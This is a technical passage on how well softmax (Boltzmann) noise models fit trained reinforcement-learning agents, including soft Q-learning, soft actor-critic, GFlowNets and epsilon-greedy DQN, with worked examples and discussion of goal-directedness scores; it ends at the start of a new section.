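A noise model can score well overall and still fit badly, so it helps to look at where its predictions fail. A softmax with one β makes three predictions that an observer can check separately: the log-odds between two actions are proportional to the difference in their values, the constant of proportionality is the same in every state, and mistakes are drawn independently on each visit to a state.

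To check proportionality, the observer plots the log-odds of pairs of actions against their action gaps. The softmax predicts a straight line through the origin with slope β, as Pitis's axioms also require. Consider a state with three actions worth 3, 2 and 0:

| Pair of actions | Action gap | Log-odds, softmax with β = 1 | Log-odds, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and second | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
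| Second and worst | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Best and worst | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |

The way the plot departs from a straight line suggests the cause. A minimum rate of random exploration flattens the line at large value gaps. Normally distributed errors bend it upwards, because they make large mistakes rarer than a softmax does. The plot needs to cover a wide range of gaps, since almost any curve looks straight over a short stretch.

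An observer who doesn't know the Q-values can still check whether log-odds add up. Under a softmax, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Any probabilities within a single state satisfy this equation, so the three comparisons have to come from separate choices.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind on 108 agents trained with PPO to find an object of a particular colour and shape in 8 × 8 mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 were copies of these that then trained on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair. For each agent, they scored the objects with the Elo method from chess and modelled the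 choice between two objects as a softmax over their scores. Scores fitted on three quarters of the data correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, which object the agent would reach more often.

This result is good evidence that the agents' preferences are consistent, which nothing in their training required, but much weaker evidence that their choice probabilities follow a softmax. Suppose an agent picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Under a softmax, it would then pick A over C 69% of the time. An agent that picked A over C 99% of the time would also count as a success, because the measure only checks which option the agent picks more often. Any other increasing curve, such as the one from normally distributed noise, could therefore score as well as the exponential. The choices are also between destinations over a whole episode, so the result doesn't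 show that the agents' individual moves follow a softmax over Q-values.

### Whether one slope fits every state

A single β implies the same slope in every state, so the natural check is to fit β separately in different groups of states, such as those near the goal and those far from it.

Error rates alone don't show whether a noise model fits a policy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied language-model agents in grid worlds and estimated their policies from action frequencies. In larger grids and grids with more obstacles, the agents took fewer optimal actions, and their policies had higher entropy and diverged more from the optimal policy. In the larger grids, accuracy also fell with distance from the goal. A constant β can produce a similar pattern, even though it looks like β varies with the state. For example, if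 the goal is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent can step either towards the goal or away from it, the action gap is 0.19 one step from the goal and 0.07 ten steps from it. With β = 20 throughout, the agent errs 2% of the time at one step and 19% at ten. To tell whether β varies, an observer has to divide the log-odds of the better action by the action gap in each state before comparing states, and the study's measures don't do this.

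Using the wrong kind of Q-value can also make a constant slope look variable. In the four-exits example, the soft-optimal agent has log-odds of −1.19 for room A over room B, while the gap in Q* is +0.2, which gives a slope of −5.9. Inside room B, the slope against Q* is exactly 1. Against soft Q-values, the slope is 1 in both places. An observer should therefore try both Q* and soft Q-values before concluding that β varies.

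If the slope varies, a model can replace the single β with a degree of suboptimality that depends on the state, as *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) does for human behaviour. But a separate β always fits perfectly in a state with two actions of unequal value, so a model with one β per state would be almost as hard to test as one with a free choice of reward. Tying β to a few features, such as the distance to the goal, keeps the model testable.

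### Mistakes that repeat

The delivery robot that wrongly rated left above right made the same mistake on every visit, and people repeat their mistakes too. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that this is why Boltzmann rationality predicts people poorly. It proposes a probability distribution over whole policies instead of single actions. Observing a mistake then raises the probability of policies that contain it, so the model predicts that the mistake is more likely to recur.

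Repeated mistakes matter even more for trained networks, and the usual measures don't detect them. Suppose two agents visit the same 50 states, each state equally often, and every state has two actions with an action gap of 1. One agent follows a softmax with β = log 9 ≈ 2.2 and errs 10% of the time in every state. The other is deterministic and is always right in 45 states and always wrong in 5.

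| | Softmax agent | Deterministic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Average log-likelihood under the softmax | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| MEG per decision | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| KL divergence from the softmax | 0 | 0.33 |
| Chance of repeating a mistake on the next visit | 10% | 100% |

A log-odds plot that pools all the states would also put both agents exactly on the line. Only the KL divergence and the repeat visits distinguish them. An observer who has only a record of behaviour would therefore need to compare visits to the same state, or to similar states, because a network that is wrong in one state is often wrong in similar ones too.

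### Good predictions from the wrong reward

A model can pass all these checks and still contain the wrong reward. Following a distinction made by Skalse and Abate, this matters when IRL is used to understand what an agent wants, but not when it is used to imitate the agent, since any reward that reproduces the behaviour is then good enough.

In another of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, a policy fitted a different utility function better than the reward it was optimal for. They widened the goal in their gridworld from one square to four and computed an optimal policy for each version. With four goal squares, the policy's MEG was 18.9 nats for the true reward and 35.4 for a utility function that a small neural network had fitted to its behaviour. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than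 the true reward did. An observer who picked the reward with the best fit would have concluded that the other goal squares were worth nothing to the agent.

The agent's training history can similarly mislead. Brown and Young found that agents retrained on a second object still valued features of the first. Even if the reward from the latest stage of training predicts these agents' behaviour well in the old maze, it is a poor guide to what they pursue in a new one.

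Even with the right noise model and unlimited data, some ambiguity about the reward remains. Skalse and Abate show that under the standard models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment it came from. If the transitions or the discount rate change, the inferred reward and the true one may have different optimal policies. They also cite a 2021 result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that combining behaviour from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

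The half-trained delivery robot illustrates the risk because two different rewards fit its behaviour equally well. One gives 2.8 for reaching the dock and 2.2 for the parcel, and the other only penalizes right turns and stopping. If an obstacle keeps the robot from reaching the dock on half its attempts, turning left is worth 1.4 and turning right 1.98 under the first reward, so the robot should turn right. Under the second reward, it should still turn left.

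## Agents trained with an entropy reward: soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic train agents to maximise reward plus α times entropy, the objective that defines the soft-optimal policy, so the soft-optimal model should fit these agents if it fits any. With exact values and no limit on the form of the policy, both algorithms converge to a softmax over soft Q-values with β = 1/α. In practice, the values are approximate and the form of the policy is often restricted. Designers may also adjust α during training or switch off the randomness afterwards. Each of these differences has a predictable effect on the model's fit.

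### Why exact training ends in a softmax

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, begin with a procedure called soft policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. The first step evaluates the current policy π:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V^π(s′)]

V^π(s) = E_π[Q^π(s, a) − α log π(a|s)]

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so these values include future entropy as well as future reward. The second step improves the policy by choosing, in each state, the allowed distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the softmax of Q^π/α.

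Suppose the delivery robot starts with a 50/50 choice everywhere and α = 1. The corridor is then worth 1 in reward plus 0.69 in entropy, so turning right is worth 0.9 × 1.69 = 1.52, compared with 1 for turning left. The improvement step raises the probability of turning right to 0.63 and the probability of driving on in the corridor to 0.88. In the second round, the corridor is worth 2.13 and turning right is worth 1.91, so the probability of turning right rises to 0.71. A third round changes nothing, so 0.71 is the soft-optimal probability.

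The improvement step can't make the policy worse. The old policy was one of the allowed choices, so the new one is at least as close to the softmax in every state, which means that it has at least as much expected Q-value plus entropy there. Applying this state by state along the path shows that the whole value rises or stays the same. Once the policy stops changing, it is the closest allowed distribution to its own softmax. If the designer allows every distribution, the closest one is the softmax itself, so

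π(a|s) = exp((Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)) / α)

Because the probabilities sum to one, V^π is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values. The Q-values therefore solve the soft Bellman equation, so the policy is soft-optimal.

An agent that hasn't reached this point falls short by a measurable amount. In a single state, the identity from Richemond and Maginnis makes the shortfall α times the KL divergence from the softmax. Adding this up along a path gives

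V_soft(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = α E_π[Σ_t γ^t KL(π ‖ π_soft in state s_t)]

The 50/50 robot has a shortfall of 0.30, of which 0.10 comes from the junction and 0.20 from the corridor. In an environment small enough to solve exactly, an experimenter could therefore use an agent's average reward and entropy to measure how far it is from soft-optimal, without comparing action probabilities.

### Soft Q-learning

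*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a deep-learning version of soft Q-learning for continuous actions. The agent stores each transition in a replay buffer, from which the algorithm draws random batches. For each transition in a batch, the algorithm uses an older copy of the Q-network to compute the target given by the soft Bellman equation, r + γ V_soft(s′). It then adjusts the current network to bring Q(s, a) closer to the target. Ordinary Q-learning does the same, but with a maximum in place of the log-sum-exp in V_soft.

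With a few discrete actions, the log-sum-exp is a short sum and the agent can draw its action straight from the softmax. With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the sum becomes an integral. The algorithm estimates it by drawing actions from some density q:

V_soft(s) ≈ α log(average of exp(Q(s, a)/α) / q(a))

If q equals the softmax policy, every term in the average is the same and the estimate is exact. Otherwise the terms vary, which makes the logarithm of their average, and therefore the estimated value, too low on average.

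Sampling from a softmax over a continuous range is also hard, so a second network learns to do it. This network takes the state and random noise and outputs an action. Stein variational gradient descent trains it by moving each action in a batch towards higher Q-values and pushing neighbouring actions apart with a force proportional to α. Without the push, the network would learn only the most probable action in each state and would closely resemble DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm.

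The clearest test of this sampler starts a point that moves in a plane at the centre of four symmetrically placed goals. The soft-optimal policy should reach each goal equally often. The agent that Haarnoja and colleagues trained reached all four, while a DDPG agent settled on one. At a position between two goals, the learned Q-values had two peaks, and the sampled actions fell on both. This is good evidence that the sampler can represent several peaks. It is weaker evidence that the actions fit a softmax, because Haarnoja and colleagues only plotted them over the learned Q-values. They did not measure the policy's distance from the exact soft-optimal policy or report how often the agent reached each goal.

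An agent that keeps several options open can still commit to one. In another experiment, a simulated snake earned reward for speed in either direction, plus a large bonus for crossing a finish line ahead of it. All the soft Q-learning agents kept trying both directions until they found the line, then swam forward, as a softmax predicts once the action gap is large compared with α. Only 80% of the DDPG agents ended up swimming forward.

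Soft Q-learning differs from Boltzmann exploration, in which an agent learns ordinary Q-values and chooses actions with a softmax over them. An agent using Boltzmann exploration chooses randomly at the current step but does not seek out states where it will have more options later. If it has learned Q* accurately, the Boltzmann-rational model describes it exactly, and the soft-optimal model does not. In the four-exits example with β = 1, this agent would more often choose the room with the single best exit, while a soft Q-learning agent would more often choose the room with four exits.

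### Soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) replaces the Stein sampler with a policy that is easier to train. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), the paper that introduced it, gave the algorithm no separate α and relied on the scale of the reward, which acts as an inverse temperature. With small rewards the policy became nearly uniform. With large ones it became nearly deterministic early in training and got stuck in poor solutions. The later version that Haarnoja and colleagues describe works as follows:

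1. The agent draws an action from its policy and stores the transition in a replay buffer.
2. Two separate Q-networks each move towards r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)), where a′ is a fresh draw from the current policy. The algorithm uses the smaller of the two networks' estimates.
3. A policy network outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian. The agent draws from this Gaussian and passes the result through the tanh function, which squashes each component into the range from −1 to 1.
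4. The policy network changes so as to lower the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a). Apart from a constant, this is α times the KL divergence from the softmax.
5. The algorithm nudges α up or down to bring the policy's average entropy towards a target.

These updates are the two steps of soft policy iteration, except that neither runs to convergence before the other begins. In the published settings, each network gets one gradient update per environment step.

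The convergence theorem for SAC guarantees only that soft policy iteration reaches the best policy among those the designer allows, and it assumes exact values and a finite set of actions. If the designer allows only squashed Gaussians, that best policy may be far from a softmax.

### Policy gradients with the same optimum

Other algorithms can target the same policy without learning Q-values explicitly. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) proved in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that soft Q-learning makes the same updates, on average, as a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions according to how well they turned out.

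The proof is easiest to follow with a single state and a reward r for each action. Any set of Q-values splits into a state value and a log-probability:

Q(a) = V + α log π(a)

where V is the log-sum-exp and π is the softmax. Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error ½(Q(a) − r)², whose gradient is

(∇V + α ∇log π(a)) × (V + α log π(a) − r)

Averaging over actions drawn from π removes the product of α ∇log π(a) and V, because the probabilities always sum to one and so the average of ∇log π(a) times any constant is zero. The other products involving ∇log π(a) add up to −α times the policy gradient, where the objective is expected reward plus α times entropy. The products involving ∇V are the gradient of a squared error in the state value. Reducing the error in Q therefore both improves the policy and fits the value. With many steps, the same calculation works if the return includes the entropy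 of later steps. Many policy-gradient methods, including PPO, leave out this later entropy and so optimize for a different policy.

Schulman and colleagues ran three tests on Atari games. The first used A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method that normally counts only the policy's entropy in the current state. They added the policy's entropy in later states to the return, set α to 0.01 and trained for 320 million frames with three random seeds. The corrected version scored as well as the standard one, or possibly better, even though the settings had been tuned for the standard one.

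The second test changed one line of DQN (deep Q-network), the standard deep version of Q-learning, replacing the maximum with a log-sum-exp. With α = 0.1 and two runs per game, it seemed to do slightly better than ordinary DQN. A version that penalised KL divergence from a uniform policy did worse, though the two versions differ only by a constant reward of α log|A| per step. Schulman and colleagues point out that a positive constant reward encourages longer episodes.

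That constant also affects reward inference. In a game with six actions and α = 0.1, choosing uniformly at random gives an entropy bonus of 0.18 per step, or a discounted total of about 18 over a long episode with γ = 0.99. A soft-optimal agent might keep a game going for this bonus alone, and an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the game rewards survival. With continuous actions, the bonus can be negative because a narrow density has negative entropy. If a SAC agent's entropy is −6, each further step adds a penalty of 6α.

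However, the soft DQN agents chose actions with an epsilon-greedy rule rather than a softmax. All the versions in the second test explored with this same rule, and only the formula for the target changed. An agent can therefore learn soft Q-values and still act in a way that neither softmax model describes, so you can't choose a noise model from the name of the training algorithm alone.

The third test compared the two kinds of update in the same A2C program. In theory, soft Q-learning gives the value error a weight of 1/α, which is 100 at α = 0.01, whereas A2C normally uses 0.5. A weight of 100 made both methods unstable, so Schulman and colleagues rescaled the gradients to match the usual setting. The learning curves were then almost identical in most games. This supports the equivalence of the updates but is weak evidence about the policies they produce, because very different action probabilities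 can earn the same score.

### Errors in the learned Q-values

If a discrete agent samples its actions from a softmax over its Q-network, its policy can differ from the soft-optimal policy only through errors in the Q-network. The agent's log-odds between two actions are exactly the difference between their learned Q-values divided by the temperature α. If every learned value is within e of the true soft Q-value, that difference is off by at most 2e and the log-odds by at most 2e/α. The KL divergence from the soft-optimal policy is also at most 2e/α.

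A small α therefore magnifies the errors. If the learned gap is off by 0.1, the log-odds are off by 0.1 at α = 1 but by 5 at α = 0.02, which changes the odds by a factor of about 150. An observer who knows α can infer the gap by multiplying the log-odds by α, and the result is off by only 0.1 in both cases.

More data from the same agent won't reduce this error. The Q-network is fixed once training ends, so the gaps between its action values are wrong in the same way on every visit to a state. The agent draws each action independently from the slightly wrong probabilities these values produce. Its behaviour therefore fits a softmax perfectly within each state, but the fitted gaps reflect the learned values rather than the true reward.

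The size of the errors in practice is less clear. Schulman and colleagues call the Q-values that Q-learning methods estimate "very inaccurate", and suggest that the equivalence with policy gradients partly explains why these methods work anyway. The papers on SAC report returns and learning speed, not the accuracy of the Q-values.

SAC also deliberately biases its value estimates downward by taking the smaller of two networks' estimates, because learning tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated. This lowers the estimate most where the networks disagree. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the smaller estimate is on average 0.56σ too low. Suppose the networks agree about a familiar action but have errors with σ = 0.2 about an unfamiliar one that is equally good. At α = 0.1, the agent would be about a third as likely to choose the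 unfamiliar action as the familiar one (log-odds of about −1.1). An observer would interpret this as a preference for the familiar action.

### Two good actions and one Gaussian

A squashed Gaussian can match a softmax closely if the Q-values have a single smooth peak. If the Q-values are quadratic in the action before squashing, a Gaussian matches exactly. In many tasks, the Q-values don't have a single peak. For example, a robot facing a pillar can pass it on the left or right, and driving straight ahead is worse than either.

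Suppose the softmax has two equal peaks, each a narrow Gaussian, with almost no probability between them. A policy that covers one peak perfectly has exactly twice the softmax's density at every action it takes, because the softmax has only half its probability there. The KL divergence is therefore

E_π[log(π / softmax)] = log 2 = 0.69 nats

A Gaussian stretched over both peaks has a higher KL divergence than one on a single peak, because much of its probability falls in the gap where the softmax is close to zero. If the peaks are eight standard deviations apart, the best Gaussian centred between them has a KL divergence of about 1.9 nats. SAC minimises this divergence, so its policy will settle on one peak. Squashing doesn't change these numbers, since KL divergence stays the same when both distributions go through the same one-to-one function.

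More generally, if a policy matches the softmax on one peak and ignores the rest, its KL divergence from the softmax is log(1/w), where w is the share of the softmax's probability on that peak. With four equal peaks, this is 1.39 nats. With two peaks that hold 70% and 30%, it is 0.36 nats for the larger and 1.20 for the smaller. Gradient descent can still end on the smaller peak, because every path to the larger one passes through worse policies.

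The loss has little effect on the agent's objective. At α = 0.1, a divergence of 0.69 nats lowers the objective by 0.07, and all of that drop can come from entropy because both routes around the pillar are equally good. The loss matters much more to someone trying to infer the reward. In a Gaussian, a point eight standard deviations from the centre has a log-density 32 below the maximum. If the two peaks lie symmetrically around zero, an observer who treats this density as a softmax with α = 0.1 will conclude that the second route is worth 3.2 less than the first, though the two are equal. The policy gives no sign of the second goal, and with a different random seed it might have given no sign of the first instead.

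A squashed Gaussian can have two peaks in one special case, when its mean is zero and its variance is above ½ before squashing. Tanh then concentrates probability near −1 and 1, so the distribution can roughly represent an agent for which hard left and hard right are equally good. It can't represent two separate peaks in the interior of the range.

Richer policies avoid the problem. The Stein sampler in soft Q-learning can cover several peaks, as the four-goal experiment shows. Haarnoja and colleagues also mention that SAC could represent several peaks with normalising flows, which pass noise through a series of invertible functions. How far these agents' policies are from a softmax depends on how well the sampler has learned, which can't be determined from pictures of sampled actions.

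### When α changes during training

In the first version of SAC, designers had to choose the reward scale separately for each task. Haarnoja and colleagues replaced this manual choice with a constraint that the policy's average entropy must be at least some target while it maximises return. The weight α becomes the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint, so training raises α when the entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above.

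The default target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions, for instance −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In one dimension, an entropy of −1 nat corresponds to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.09 on a range from −1 to 1. The target roughly fixes how much the agent's actions vary, and training adjusts α to produce that amount of variation.

Suppose a single action a has the Q-value −½ka², where k says how quickly the value drops away from the best action. The softmax is then a Gaussian with variance α/k (squashing changes little for a density this narrow). Multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies k by it too:

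| Rewards multiplied by | k | Standard deviation with α fixed at 0.1 | α tuned to an entropy of −1 | β = 1/α | Standard deviation with tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.079 | 12.6 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.071 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.79 | 1.3 | 0.089 |

Stronger rewards make an agent with a fixed α more precise, as a noise model with a fixed β assumes, but they don't change the behavior of an agent with a tuned α. An observer who uses one tuned agent's β for another will therefore get the strength of the second agent's reward wrong, by a factor of ten in the last row. The observer can avoid this error by reading α from the training record, if there is one.

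Even with tuning, all states share one α at any moment, as in the softmax model, so a plot of log-odds against soft Q-values should still have a single slope. Haarnoja and colleagues' exact derivation, for a task with a fixed number of steps, gives each time step its own α, but their practical algorithm doesn't make α depend on the time step. They constrain the average entropy over states rather than the entropy in each state, so that the policy can be less random where mistakes lose a lot of reward.

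The slope β changes during training. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the size of the rewards depends on the policy, which improves as it learns, so α has to change too. A record that pools behaviour from early and late in training therefore mixes several values of β. Because α, the policy and the Q-networks are all updated at the same time, an agent that stops training while α is still changing may have Q-values that reflect an earlier α, in which case its policy isn't exactly soft-optimal for the current one.

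### Evaluation with the mean action

Designers often turn off a SAC agent's randomness after training. *Soft Actor-Critic* recommends this for best performance, and both papers on SAC evaluate their agents using the mean of the policy's Gaussian instead of sampling from it. On a simulated four-legged robot, the mean action generally earned a higher return than sampled actions.

This removes everything the softmax model was meant to explain. A deterministic agent with the same training takes the same action whether its action gaps are large or small, so its choices give no information about their size. An observer who fits a finite β will also count each repetition of a choice as new evidence, as with the half-trained delivery robot.

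The deterministic agent is also suboptimal, because it acts on soft Q-values, which include entropy that it will no longer collect. In the four-exits example with α = 1, an agent that takes the most probable action at every step always chooses the room with four worse exits. An observer who sees no randomness and assumes the agent is nearly perfect would conclude that the best exit is in that room. *Soft Actor-Critic* likewise notes that the mean action, which its robots use, does not in general maximise return. The mean action does maximise return in linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard case in control theory.

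If a squashed Gaussian policy puts most of its probability near both ends of the action range, its mean action is zero, which may be worse than either extreme. For example, a robot that steers left or right around a pillar when it samples its actions would drive into the pillar if it took the mean action.

Before fitting a noise model to a SAC agent, an observer has to know whether the recorded actions come from training, when the agent samples them, or from evaluation, since the same network produces both.

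### Samplers with a known target

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) make it easier to check an agent against a softmax because the correct distribution is known in advance. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, such as a molecule from fragments, and is trained to make the probability of each finished object x proportional to a given positive reward R(x). *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) uses a soft reinforcement-learning agent as the sampler, so its experiments measure how close such agents come to their exact optimum.

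When an agent receives a reward of log R(x) for finishing object x, and α = 1, the soft-optimal policy gives each path to x a probability proportional to R(x). If n(x) paths lead to x, the agent produces x with probability proportional to n(x) R(x), so it doesn't sample objects in proportion to R(x) when some have more paths than others. Suppose an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of an 8 × 8 grid, moves one square right or up at a time, and can stop on any square. The top-right corner has 3,432 paths and the bottom-right corner has one. With equal rewards, the agent would stop at the top-right corner 3,432 times as often as at the bottom-right.

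This is the four-exits effect on a larger scale. An observer who assumed the agent picks final squares by a softmax over their rewards would overestimate the far corner's reward by log 3,432 ≈ 8.1.

Tiapkin and colleagues remove the bias by changing the intermediate rewards. They choose a fixed backward policy, which gives each partly built object a probability distribution over the states that could have come before it. The agent's reward for each step is the logarithm of that step's backward probability. If an object has two equally likely predecessors, the step into it from either one has a reward of −log 2 ≈ −0.69. For any finished object x, the backward probabilities of all its paths sum to one, so the path count cancels and the agent produces x with probability proportional to R(x).

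The correction works only if α = 1. A different α would rescale the step rewards as well as the final one, and the effect of multiple paths would no longer cancel. Tiapkin and colleagues give this as one reason that earlier researchers found soft reinforcement learning biased for this task. Those researchers used PPO with α below 1 and SAC with automatically tuned α, and gave no reward for intermediate steps.

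The main comparison with a known distribution uses two- and four-dimensional grids. The agent starts at one corner, increases one coordinate at a time, and can stop anywhere. The reward is high in regions near the corners and very low between them, so an agent can easily miss some of the high-reward regions. The error is the mean absolute difference, over all cells, between the target probability of stopping in a cell and the observed frequency. Each agent trained on a million paths, and the frequencies come from the most recent 200,000.

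Tiapkin and colleagues tested several algorithms with discrete actions. SoftDQN is soft Q-learning with a softmax over a Q-network. Munchausen DQN adds a fraction m of the log-probability of the chosen action to the reward. This changes the effective entropy weight to (1 − m) times the temperature of the network's softmax, so with m = 0.15 they set the temperature to 1.18 to keep the effective weight at 1. Reading α from the softmax in the program would therefore give a value 18% too high. They also tested a discrete version of SAC with α fixed at 1.

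SoftDQN and Munchausen DQN performed almost equally well, and both approached the target faster than SAC in most of the grids. Munchausen DQN also converged faster than three methods designed for GFlowNets when all of them used the same fixed backward policy, though one of those methods sometimes overtook it when allowed to learn the backward policy. The paper plots the errors as curves, averaged over three runs, but doesn't include a table of final values. The curves are hard to compare across grids because even two distributions with no overlap would have an error of 2 divided by the number of squares, which is only 0.03 on an 8 × 8 grid and smaller on larger ones.

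These experiments are the most direct evidence here that trained agents can come close to soft-optimality, but they measure only where the agent ends up. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the distributions of final squares is at most the divergence between the distributions of whole paths. A small error in the final squares therefore doesn't guarantee accurate action probabilities, since an agent can reach every square at the right rate while taking some routes more often than a soft-optimal policy would. The last 200,000 paths also come from a policy that was still learning.

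An exact comparison isn't possible on larger tasks. For one such task, building molecules, there were about 10¹⁶ possible states and between 100 and 2,000 actions in each. Tiapkin and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the log-reward of test molecules and the log-probability that the agent would build them. Munchausen DQN beat two of the GFlowNet methods and roughly matched the third. SoftDQN did as well or better, except when the rewards were most sharply peaked.

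However, a correlation doesn't test the temperature. If an agent's log-probabilities rise half as fast as the log-rewards, the correlation is still perfect, but the agent's β is half what it should be. A third task, with strings of 120 bits, used rank correlation, which can't distinguish a softmax from any other increasing function of reward. To test soft-optimality in such tasks, an experimenter would need to report the slope of log-probability against log-reward, which should be 1.

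## Epsilon-greedy and deterministic agents

Many agents that learn Q-values don't use a softmax to choose actions. DQN takes the action with the highest learned Q-value, except when its exploration rule picks one at random. The probability of picking a random action doesn't depend on how bad that action is, so the softmax model can describe the agent's behavior badly even if the agent has learned its task perfectly.

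### How DQN acts

DQN learns its Q-values from targets that contain a maximum over the next actions (Tang and Berseth, 2024, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*). To act, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value (the argmax) with probability 1 − ε, and picks uniformly among all |A| actions with probability ε. The argmax action therefore has probability 1 − ε + ε/|A|, and every other action has probability ε/|A|.

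The maximum in DQN's target assumes the best action at every later step, so the learned values ignore the agent's own future exploration. A DQN agent will walk along the edge of a cliff if that is the shortest route, although a random step will occasionally make it fall. The Boltzmann-rational model also uses Q*, so it differs from DQN only in how it turns those values into action probabilities.

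With three actions worth 3, 2 and 0, and ε = 0.1, an epsilon-greedy agent is equally likely to choose the second action and the worst. Removing the best action raises the odds of the second over the worst to 19 to 1. A softmax with β = 1 keeps these odds at 7.4 to 1 in both cases, as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires. In Pitis's comparison of exploration rules, epsilon-greedy also fails policy monotonicity, because it gives the second-best and worst actions the same probability. An agent with ε = 0 satisfies value IIA away from ties, but it still fails policy monotonicity because it gives all inferior actions a probability of zero.

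### One agent, two values of β

A softmax with a single β can fail to fit an epsilon-greedy agent even when each state has only two actions. Suppose an agent with ε = 0.1 faces two such states, and the actions differ in value by 0.1 in the first and by 10 in the second. The agent takes the worse action 5% of the time in both states, so the log-odds of the better action are log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in both. To match them, the softmax needs β = 2.94/0.1 = 29.4 in the first state and β = 2.94/10 = 0.294 in the second.

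An observer who fits one β to all the data gets about 0.30:

| | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent takes the better action | 95% | 95% |
| β fitted to this state alone | 29.4 | 0.294 |
| Better action under the pooled β of 0.30 | 51% | 95% |
| KL divergence from the pooled model | 0.48 | below 0.001 |

The pooled model is almost exactly right in the second state and little better than a coin toss in the first. To see why the estimate isn't a compromise, let p₁ and p₂ be the model's probabilities of the better action in the two states. The likelihood is highest when

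0.1 × (0.95 − p₁) + 10 × (0.95 − p₂) = 0

This condition makes the model lose as much value through mistakes as the agent does. The agent loses an average of 0.005 per visit in the first state and 0.5 in the second, so the second state almost entirely determines β. A β of 29.4 would fit the first state but would give each mistake in the second a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁸.

More data doesn't help, because the agent behaves the same way in both states. An observer who didn't know the gaps and assumed a softmax would conclude that the two gaps were equal.

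### The CliffWorld scores

MacDermott and colleagues' gridworld experiments show a similar failure in a task with many steps. In their CliffWorld environment, the agent starts in the top left corner of a 4 × 10 grid and has to reach a goal in the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on a cliff square and −1 on every other square. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square upwards.

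"Measuring Goal-Directedness" scores policies by maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better the best-fitting soft-optimal policy predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess does. It computes one score with the true reward and another with a learned reward. The learned reward is a small neural network that takes the grid square as input and is trained to make those predictions as accurate as possible.

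| Policy | MEG, true reward | MEG, learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |

The first row comes from an experiment on the size of the goal, and the others from an experiment on ε. MEG adds up over decisions, so the fall from 37.8 to 2.4 means little unless both experiments used the same episode length. The paper doesn't give the length or state that the settings match. If the agent has four moves, a score of 37.8 takes at least 28 decisions. Over 28 decisions, no model of an agent with ε = 0.1 could score above about 29, or about 27 if exploration always avoids the best move. The learned reward's 26.1 is just below both limits, which is consistent with shared settings but doesn't prove them.

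Comparing 2.4 with 26.1 is safer, because both scores describe the same policy. MEG equals the policy's KL divergence from uniform minus its KL divergence from the nearest soft-optimal policy. KL divergence can't be negative, so the score of 26.1 means the policy is at least 26.1 nats from uniform. Its score of 2.4 for the true reward then means it is at least 23.7 nats from the nearest soft-optimal policy for that reward. So the low score is mostly due to a poor fit, not to the agent's randomness.

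The likely cause is the same as in the two-state example. MacDermott and colleagues show that the best β is the one at which the soft-optimal policy earns the same average return as the agent. Random steps near the cliff lose a lot of reward, and a softmax agent rarely takes them unless β is low. But a low β also makes the model nearly random in safe squares, where the agent still takes the best move at least 90% of the time.

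A learned reward can avoid this by making all mistakes about equally bad. In the two-state example, the true gaps of 0.1 and 10 give a total MEG of 0.51 over two decisions, while a false reward with a gap of 2.94 in each state gives 0.99. In CliffWorld, a similar reward would make the cliff look much less dangerous than it is. The best possible score could be higher than 26.1, because the search for a learned reward can stop at a local optimum. For the optimal policy, the search found a reward that scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8.

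The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low. When the model's return matches the agent's, MEG equals the maximum possible entropy minus the model's entropy. A score of 2.4 implies that a policy with more than 90% of the maximum entropy gets the same return as an agent that explores only a tenth of the time. The exact number needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, although the two-state example also predicts a large gap between the scores.

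With the true reward and the correct epsilon-greedy noise model, the score would equal the policy's full divergence from uniform, which is at least 26.1. The score of 2.4 is therefore not evidence against the agent pursuing the true reward.

### Agents with no randomness

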